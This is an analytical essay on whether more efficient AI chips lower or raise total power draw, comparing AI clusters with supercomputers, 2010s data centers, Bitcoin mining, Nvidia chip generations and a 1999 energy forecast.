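If factories can make only a fixed number of chips, the effect of an efficiency gain on total power draw depends on how designers use it. Suppose they make a chip that does the same work on a tenth of the power, counting its share of cooling and other equipment. Total power draw then falls by 90 percent, since buyers can't spend the saving on additional chips. If designers instead make a chip that does ten times the work on the same power, total power draw doesn't change.

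Chip designers have mostly chosen more speed. In the leading AI clusters, power per chip rose about 20% a year from 2019 to 2025. A chip shortage makes this choice more attractive, because a buyer who can get only 100,000 chips will want each one to do as much as possible.

An AI chip has several parts that are hard to make. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces the processor. Memory makers supply stacks of very fast memory, and advanced packaging joins the processor and memory on a shared base. A shortage at any of these stages limits the number of finished chips. A new processor that needs the same memory and packaging doesn't relieve a shortage of either, even if it uses far less electricity.

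Scarcity also lets suppliers keep part of the benefit. In the table above, a supplier could raise its price per unit of speed by 28 percent, taking all of the site owner's extra profit, and the owner would still be willing to buy. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75 percent for its fiscal year ending in January 2025, so only a quarter of its revenue went to producing what it sold. That margin shows how far prices could fall if chips became plentiful, even without better technology, although not all of it comes from scarcity, because Nvidia also has to pay for research and software.

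While the number of chips is fixed, high prices mainly affect who gets the money and don't change how much computing the industry can install. Over a few years they may matter more, because they give suppliers a reason to pay for new factories.

A technology that avoids these bottlenecks could raise power draw even if it were no more efficient than existing chips. Suppose factories can make enough ordinary AI chips each year to fill 20 gigawatts of data centers. A new kind of chip that was made in other factories and needed no scarce memory or packaging might fill another 10 gigawatts. With equal efficiency, the computing and power draw added each year would both rise by half, as long as there was money and electricity for the new sites. An analog in-memory chip, which stores a model's weights inside the processor, might avoid the memory shortage, though existing ones hold far too few weights.

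LineShine is a real example of a chip shortage, though governments rather than factories caused it. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, explains that American export controls kept the Shenzhen center from using American GPUs, so it built the machine entirely from domestic CPUs. The center could build a larger machine than El Capitan because it had a supply of chips it could get. Better efficiency can't explain the size, since LineShine does less work per watt.

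### Are AI companies taking chips from laboratories?

If chips are scarce, AI companies may outbid public laboratories for them. The November 2026 TOP500 list looks like a sign of this. It had only 27 new systems, the lowest number ever "by a wide margin", according to TOP500. 翁 reports from Network World that the list's organizers said new hardware is increasingly going into large AI clusters, and that growth has shifted from machines built for single huge calculations to systems that serve many jobs and users.

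Earlier lists make this explanation less convincing. The 2019 and 2020 figures below come from ServeTheHome, the 2025 figure from The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025), and the June 2026 figure from Tarre's *AMD chips power 191 supercomputers as rankings shift* (2026).

| List | New systems |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | 94 |
| November 2019 | 102 |
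| June 2020 | 58 |
| November 2020 | 44 |
| November 2025 | 45 |
| June 2026 | 44 |
| November 2026 | 27 |

Most of the fall happened between 2019 and 2020, two years before ChatGPT. TOP500 (2020) described that November's number as the smallest since the list began. AI buyers can't have caused that drop, although they may have helped keep the number low afterwards. They might explain the recent fall from 44 to 27, but that is a single data point.

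The list's low turnover may have other causes. In 2025, The Next Platform attributed a weak list partly to the timing of upgrades and funding. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, writes that running Linpack has become a distraction for owners of private clusters. If more owners skip the test, the list will show fewer new systems even if just as many exist. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) describes the low turnover as a sign of a mature market.

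Public buyers were also still getting AI-capable chips. The number of systems on the list with accelerators rose from 275 to 291 in six months, and Oak Ridge's Lux entered the list within about a year of its announcement. But the highest-ranked new entry, South Korea's HANGANG, uses Nvidia chips from the same generation as the H100 of 2022. Newer chips may have been unavailable or too expensive, but public purchases often take years anyway.

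AI companies have probably made it harder for some laboratories to buy chips, since they buy far more from the same few suppliers. The total Linpack speed of the TOP500 rose only 4.4 percent between June and November, while Epoch AI estimates that the amount of AI computing added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. This contrast doesn't show that AI companies took hardware from laboratories. A laboratory whose supplier delayed its order or raised the price because of AI demand would be better evidence, but TOP500's announcement doesn't identify one or give any cause for the slow growth.

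### Nine gigawatts by 2030

In 2025, Pilz and colleagues projected that if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. They thought companies could probably get the chips and the money. They were less sure about the power, which equals the output of nine nuclear reactors and is more than any existing industrial site needs.

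The largest site in November 2026, Amazon's in New Carlisle, has a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. To reach 9 gigawatts by June 2030, the record would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year, slower than its recent growth. If it kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 9 gigawatts in mid-2029. New Carlisle's figure excludes cooling, so the real gap is slightly smaller. Some companies already plan sites on a similar scale. Mark Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana could grow to 5 gigawatts over several years.

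But the growth rate isn't a very good guide once a site becomes large compared with its surroundings. A 9-gigawatt cluster running at an average of 71 percent of its capacity, as Epoch AI assumes for AI equipment, would use 56 terawatt-hours a year. That is almost 6 percent of what the International Energy Agency expects the world's data centers to use in 2030, and about a seventh of the growth it expects from AI. A company may find it easier to spread 9 gigawatts over several sites and split its training among them, as Pilz and colleagues suggest.

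Money could also become the limit. The projected $200 billion for one cluster is nearly as much as Amazon plans to spend in 2026 on all its data centers, warehouses and other long-lived assets.

The projection assumes each chip will use much more electricity. Colossus had 200,000 chips and needed about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. The 2030 cluster would have ten times as many chips and need 4.5 kilowatts per chip. A shortage of chips therefore wouldn't necessarily keep power draw down.

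The projection also includes the usual improvement in efficiency. If a new technology beat that trend tenfold, the same computing would need only 900 megawatts, less than New Carlisle can already supply. But a company that had secured 9 gigawatts would probably want to use all of it, if it could get and afford ten times as many chips.

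## Do other commercial computing records predict AI better?

The ordinary data centers that handled the world's websites, email and video in the 2010s had paying customers, as AI companies do. Between 2010 and 2018 their computing output rose about 550 percent, but their electricity use rose only about 6 percent. Bitcoin mining is also a commercial business, but its electricity use kept growing even as its hardware became vastly more efficient. Commercial computing therefore offers precedents both for electricity use staying nearly flat as efficiency improves and for it continuing to grow. How well either one predicts AI depends on how much it has in common with AI.

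### The plateau of 2010 to 2018

No official statistics cover the world's data centers, so researchers have to model their electricity use. A quick method scales up an old estimate in line with something easier to count, such as internet traffic or investment. Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, report that this method led some often-cited studies to conclude that electricity use might have doubled since 2010.

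Masanet and four colleagues, whose 2020 study in *Science* produced the 6 percent figure, counted equipment instead. In this "bottom-up" method, they multiplied the number of devices of each type by the electricity one device uses and added up the results. They then multiplied the total by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a building's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.5 means that cooling and other overheads use half as much energy as the computing equipment.

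The figures below come from a co-author, Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*.

| Quantity | 2018 level ÷ 2010 level |
|---|---|
| Electricity use (194 to 205 terawatt-hours) | 1.06 |
| Programs running, counted as virtual machines | 6.5 |
| Data center internet traffic | 11 |
| Storage capacity | 26 |
| Physical servers | 1.3 |
| PUE | 0.75 |

These figures imply that the average server ran five times as many programs in 2018 as in 2010 (6.5 ÷ 1.3). The extra servers and the lower overheads almost canceled out, since 1.3 × 0.75 is about 0.98. Leaving aside storage and networks, total electricity use could stay flat if each server drew about as much power as before.

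Part of this saving came from better chips and disks, which can keep improving. But much of it came from virtualization, software that lets one server do the work of several, and that saving is hard to repeat. Suppose a server draws half its maximum power when idle, and the rest in proportion to its work. Five servers that are each 20 percent busy then draw three times as much power as one fully busy server doing the same work. Moving the work onto one server saves two thirds of the electricity, but that server then has no spare capacity to take on more work.

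Companies also moved most of their programs from small server rooms to huge cloud data centers with efficient cooling. That saving is limited too, because PUE, a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, can't fall below 1. Mytton reports in *Data center energy and AI in 2025* that the average PUE fell from 2.5 in 2007 to 1.58 in 2023 but was flat in the last few years of that period. Cutting the average from 1.58 to 1 would save only another 37 percent of the energy.

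Cheaper computing probably created some new demand, but this rebound among paying customers wasn't large enough to cause backfire. Backfire would mean that data centers used more electricity in 2018 than they would have used without the efficiency gains, which could be true even though total use stayed flat. At 2010 efficiency, electricity use would have grown as fast as computing output, so backfire was possible only if output would have grown by less than 6 percent in eight years without the gains. Such slow growth is hard to believe, because smartphones and streaming spread across the world in those years.

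The 6 percent figure is uncertain. *How much energy do data centers use?* describes a review of 258 estimates that found only two research groups with credible global models. For 2020, one group estimated 196 terawatt-hours and the other estimated 400. If the higher estimate is right, electricity use may have grown substantially during the decade, though almost certainly by much less than sixfold.

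### Why the plateau ended

Data center electricity use in the United States was already rising before 2018. ITPro's *Data center power demand to triple in US off AI boom* puts it at about 60 terawatt-hours a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 in 2018 and 176 in 2023. Berkeley Lab attributes the growth since 2017 largely to AI servers. According to Data Center Dynamics, the lab's earlier forecast did not account for these servers, and actual use in 2018 was higher than in any scenario the lab had published two years before.

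The laboratory's latest *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024. It projects 649 terawatt-hours for 2030, or 11.8 percent of American electricity, with a range from 521 to 843.

AI ended the plateau in electricity use through rapid growth in computing capacity, not slow improvement in hardware. During the plateau, computing output grew about 26 percent a year and the energy per program fell about 20 percent a year, so electricity use barely grew. Efficiency in the leading AI clusters has improved somewhat faster than that. But the world's AI computing capacity has recently more than tripled each year, and at the plateau's rate of efficiency improvement, its electricity use would still grow about 2.6-fold a year.

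Ordinary data centers resemble AI in that they have private owners and paying customers, and some of the same companies run both. The biggest difference is how much unused capacity ordinary data centers had in 2010. AI companies have some as well, since Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030 the servers that run models for users will work at only 20 percent of their capability. However, they also assume that an idle AI server draws just 20 percent of its rated power. If power rises in a straight line with use, as assumed earlier, filling those servers completely would save at most 44 percent of the electricity they use for the same work. Companies could not save that much, because they need spare capacity for busy hours.

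The plateau also depended on what customers wanted. A company with a working email system gains little from running more copies of it, whereas AI customers have so far kept moving to larger models and longer tasks. If AI models became good enough for most work, the 2010s would become a better precedent.

### Bitcoin and the fixed reward

Bitcoin miners run computers that make guesses, called hashes, until one meets a condition set by the network. The winner adds a block of transactions to the public record and receives new coins. After every 2,016 blocks, the software adjusts the difficulty so that a block takes about ten minutes on average, no matter how many computers are guessing. More computing therefore produces more coins only until the next adjustment.

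Bitcoin miners changed their hardware more thoroughly than any government laboratory did. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) describes how they started with ordinary processors in 2009 and were using graphics chips by October 2010. In 2011 they turned to FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure. Since 2013 they have used ASICs, which can only compute hashes. These changes raised the number of hashes per joule by several orders of magnitude.

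Efficiency kept improving after that. From the start of 2021 to the end of 2024, the energy needed for a trillion hashes fell from a little over 60 joules to 23.7. The network's speed rose 455 percent over the same period, so its electricity use still rose 111 percent.

A simple break-even condition explains why better machines didn't reduce the total. Miners as a group can't spend more on electricity for long than they earn, so:

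maximum power = daily reward ÷ (24 hours × price of electricity)

This formula doesn't include the efficiency of the machines. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) gives miners' revenue on December 6, 2026, as $19.04 a day for each petahash (a thousand trillion hashes) per second. *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (BTC Mining Markets, 2026) puts the whole network at about 1.04 million petahashes per second, so all miners together earned about $19.8 million a day.

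The table uses two mid-2024 median costs from the Cambridge survey, $45 per megawatt-hour for electricity alone and $55.50 including miners' other running costs. The last row uses revenue of $25.70 per petahash, which CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* calculated for November 30.

| Date | Daily reward | Cost per megawatt-hour | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 6 | $19.8 million | $45 | 18.3 gigawatts |
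| December 6 | $19.8 million | $55.50 | 14.8 gigawatts |
| November 30 | $26.7 million | $45 | 24.7 gigawatts |

A fall in the price of bitcoin cut the sustainable power draw of mining by about a quarter in less than a week, although the machines hadn't changed.

Suppose every miner could get a machine that needed half the energy per hash, at no extra cost. In the first row, the average machine breaks even at 17.6 joules per trillion hashes. The new machines would use 8.8 joules, so mining would be very profitable and miners would add more of them. The network would raise the difficulty, and each machine would earn fewer coins. Miners would stop expanding when the network was twice as fast and drew 18.3 gigawatts again.

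The formula gives an upper limit, because miners also pay for their machines. CCAF, the Cambridge center behind the survey, notes that a calculation based on electricity alone leaves out hardware, rent and labor. If hardware took half of the reward, at most half would be left for electricity. *Factors determining maximum energy consumption of Bitcoin miners* (2021) likewise bases its upper limit on equipment costs, energy prices and the price of bitcoin. A more efficient but much more expensive machine could therefore lower the network's power draw. A more expensive AI chip could do the same under a fixed budget.

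Over shorter periods, miners adjust by switching off old machines. Belov calculates that at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, Bitmain's S21 XP earns $5.14 a day and uses $4.37 of electricity, while the older S19K Pro earns $2.28 and uses $3.31. Cambridge Judge Business School's *A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact* estimates that electricity use fell in 2022 when mining became less profitable, even though the network got faster. That estimate comes from a model that assumes miners run only profitable machines, so it isn't independent proof that they do.

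Revenue and computing don't move together every week. In the two weeks before November 27, the price of bitcoin fell 7 percent while the network ran faster than in the previous period. Still, *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022) identifies the coin's price as the most important influence on electricity use and concludes that more efficient hardware would do little to reduce it.

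### Why Bitcoin is an extreme case

Bitcoin's software fixes the number of new coins per block at 3.125 until about April 2028, and users' fees add less than 1 percent. Miners compete for a reward that doesn't depend on their total computing. Like a laboratory with a fixed budget, they have an elasticity of exactly one, so even in Bitcoin, better hardware by itself causes a rebound of at most about 100 percent. Electricity use grew beyond that because the coins became more valuable.

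In AI, the available revenue can depend on the amount of computing. Better models may attract new customers, which would make the rebound larger than Bitcoin's. But AI customers can also decide that they have enough, which would make it smaller. Bitcoin's demand for computing doesn't level off in this way, because its network always makes the puzzle harder when miners add machines.

Electricity is also a much larger expense for miners, relative to their finances, than for AI companies. At Belov's figures, it takes 85 percent of the S21 XP's revenue, compared with 7 percent of the yearly cost of an AI data center in Epoch AI's model. A chip that halved electricity use would greatly improve a miner's finances but barely change an AI company's. An S21 XP also brings in only about $515,000 per megawatt a year, while an AI site needs about $8.5 million per megawatt to break even.

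That gap helps explain why some miners converted their sites to AI. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that mining difficulty fell 19.9 percent between November 2025 and late July 2026, as revenue dropped and companies redirected power to AI. Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf signed AI data center deals worth billions of dollars. The network has since regained much of its speed. These conversions may be a more useful precedent for AI's own footprint than the mining itself, because the sites' grid connections were still valuable to someone else after their first use stopped being profitable.

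### AI's own chip generations

The most relevant record is AI's own. Nvidia has sold five main generations of AI chips since 2017: V100, A100, H100, Blackwell (the B200 and related chips) and Rubin. The speeds below are Nvidia's ratings for 16-bit arithmetic. The power figures are also Nvidia's ratings, except Rubin's, which comes from press reports. Nvidia doesn't publish a price list, so the prices are rough market figures, not adjusted for inflation.

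| Chip | Year | Teraflops | Watts | Teraflops per watt | Price | Price per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 | 0.42 | $10,000 | $33 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 | $12,500 | $31 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 700 | 1.41 | $30,000 | $43 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 | $35,000 | $35 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 1,800–2,300 | 1.7–2.2 | – | – |

From the V100 to the B200, speed per watt rose 5.4-fold and speed per dollar 5.1-fold. A chip's price and power draw both more than tripled, so the price per watt hardly changed. As with the leading clusters, a company with a fixed budget would therefore have used about the same amount of power. A company that wanted only the speed of Summit's 27,648 V100s could replace them with about 1,540 B200s and cut the chips' power draw from 8.3 megawatts to 1.5.

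Rubin appears to break the efficiency trend only at 16 bits. At 4 bits, Nvidia advertises about five times Blackwell's speed, which would be two to three times Blackwell's speed per watt. Whether Rubin is a large improvement therefore depends on how much of their work developers can do with 4-bit numbers.

The next table compares a very large cluster from each generation except Rubin, which is too new to include. The number of A100s comes from press reports about the cluster that trained GPT-4. That cluster's power is an estimate that assumes the same overhead per chip as Colossus. The power figure for Colossus 2 leaves out cooling.

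| Chip | Cluster | Number of chips | Megawatts | Chip's efficiency ÷ previous chip's | Cluster's power ÷ previous cluster's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Summit, 2018 | 27,648 | 13 | – | – |
| A100 | OpenAI's, 2022 | 25,000 | 21 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| H100 | Colossus, 2025 | 200,000 | 300 | 1.8 | 14 |
| Blackwell | Colossus 2, 2026 | over 550,000 | 946 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Each new chip brought a similar gain in efficiency, but the clusters grew at very different rates. Power draw rose about 13 percent a year from the V100 cluster to the A100 cluster, close to the rate for government machines, and then about 2.4-fold a year from the A100 cluster to the H100 cluster. ChatGPT came out between the A100 and H100 clusters, in November 2022, and changed how much investors thought AI could earn.

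This suggests that enthusiasm mattered more than efficiency, but the evidence rests on only three steps, and the clusters had different owners (a government bought Summit). The two causes are also hard to separate in principle, because more efficient chips made it affordable to train the models that created the enthusiasm, and that enthusiasm attracted the money for the next chips.

Since then, hardware budgets and efficiency have both risen almost continuously, which makes it hard to tell whether efficiency affects budgets. From 2019 to 2025, hardware budgets for the leading clusters grew 1.9-fold a year and efficiency grew 1.34-fold. Budgets may have grown for other reasons, with no effect from efficiency. Or each 1 percent gain in efficiency may have raised budgets by 2.2 percent, which would produce the same growth (1.34^2.2 is about 1.9). The two explanations fit the record equally well,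 but a sudden tenfold gain in efficiency would leave budgets unchanged under the first and raise them about 150-fold under the second.

Separating the two causes would take a period when only one of them changed. Autumn 2026 is a partial example, because the smaller cloud companies cut back while the chips stayed the same. The opposite case, a large jump in efficiency while investors are losing interest, hasn't happened in AI yet.

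A limited supply of chips makes the record even harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues learned from market analysts that the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip package, currently limits sales. The analysts therefore forecast how much silicon factories will produce, and Smith and colleagues use that forecast to estimate power draw, because power rises with die size. In such a forecast, better efficiency increases the computing done by the same silicon but doesn't directly affect electricity use.

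Better chips could still lower electricity use by making owners retire old ones sooner. Smith and colleagues tested an average life of four years instead of five, with sales unchanged. Fewer servers were then running at any time, and electricity use in 2030 was 9 percent lower. But if owners bought extra chips to replace the ones they retired, that saving would shrink or disappear.

### The forecast of 1999

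During the internet boom, many people also expected computers to need enormous amounts of electricity. In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in the *Forbes* article "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" that moving 2 megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article.

American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* quotes Huber and Mills's main calculation. They calculated that at least 100 million devices on the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 8 percent of American electricity, and that all computers and chip factories together used 13 percent. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would need half the electric grid within a decade.

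Researchers at Berkeley Lab checked Mills's assumptions one by one and, in *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), cut his estimate of the internet's electricity use by about a factor of eight. Mills defended his figures before Congress in February 2000, and Koomey answered him point by point in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000). Koomey estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment accounted for about 3 percent of American electricity use, including the energy needed to make the equipment.

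Much of the disagreement was over how much power a personal computer uses. Mills assumed that a computer and its monitor drew 1,000 watts, while measurements showed 150 to 200. The 290 billion kilowatt-hours come to 2,900 a year for each of the 100 million devices, about what a 1,000-watt computer would use running eight hours a day. A 175-watt computer running for the same time would use about 500.

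Koomey also looked for the effect in national statistics. If computers had been adding demand as fast as Mills claimed, growth in total electricity use should have sped up. Instead, electricity sales had grown 2.6 percent a year from 1985 to 1995 and only 2.1 percent a year since, even as internet use grew rapidly.

Mills also made the mistake of inferring power use from spending. He argued that Americans had installed over $1 trillion of information technology in three years and that all of it plugged into a wall. Koomey replied that spending on mainframe computers was higher than ten years earlier, but that each machine used less than half as much power because manufacturers had switched to CMOS transistors. Forecasters can estimate power draw from spending only if they know the hardware cost per watt. That cost has been fairly stable for AI chips, so they can estimate megawatts from budgets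 with some confidence today, but a new kind of hardware could make the same reasoning fail as badly as it did in 1999.

By 2010, data centers used about 2 percent of American electricity, according to a report quoted by NASEO (2026), the association of state energy officials. That figure excludes home and office computers, but it is far below half of the grid's electricity.

The failure of this forecast doesn't mean that current ones are wrong too. Mills was wrong about how much electricity computers were already using, whereas Smith and colleagues start from equipment that companies have bought. Koomey's statistical test also gives a different result now, because Smith and colleagues expect data centers to account for a third of the growth in American electricity use from 2024 to 2030. They forecast that data centers will use 11.8 percent of the country's electricity in 2030, close to the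 13 percent that Mills claimed for computers three decades earlier.

Even so, Smith and colleagues have good information about chip orders only six months to two years ahead. Recent forecasts of how many AI chips will ship in 2030 are as low as half of earlier ones, while revenue forecasts have risen, because the industry is moving to fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips. Multiplying the old number of chips by the power of the new ones could have overestimated total computing power by a factor of two.

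### How the records compare with AI

The table rates each record by how closely its conditions match those of frontier AI in late 2026. AI's own record matches best, but it covers less than a decade, most of it a boom, and only one basic type of hardware. The ratings are judgments, and adding them up would be misleading because a single mismatch can decide the outcome. For example, Bitcoin's rivalry is at least as intense as AI's, but its fixed reward alone determines how miners respond to a better chip.

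| | Government supercomputers | Data centers, 2010–2018 | Bitcoin mining | AI chips since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Poor: scientists don't pay for their time | Partial: customers paid, but their needs grew more slowly | Poor: the network pays a fixed number of coins | Close: paying customers, growing fast |
| Finance | Poor: legislatures set budgets years ahead | Partial: private money, mostly from existing businesses | Partial: private money that follows the coin's price | Close: company cash, then debt and new shares |
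| Workload | Poor: 64-bit simulations, often limited by memory | Poor: many small programs on underused servers | Poor: one simple calculation, repeated endlessly | Close: training and running models, with ever shorter numbers |
| Rivalry | Partial: occasional races between countries | Partial: competition over price and service | Partial: constant, but for a fixed prize | Close: competition over both quality and price |
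| Binding limit | Poor: budgets and a power ceiling chosen by planners | Poor: customers' needs | Poor: the reward compared with the electricity bill | Close: money at first, then also chips and electricity |
| What happened to power draw | Rose slowly, with some falls | Almost flat worldwide | Rose and fell with revenue | Rose slowly, then very fast |
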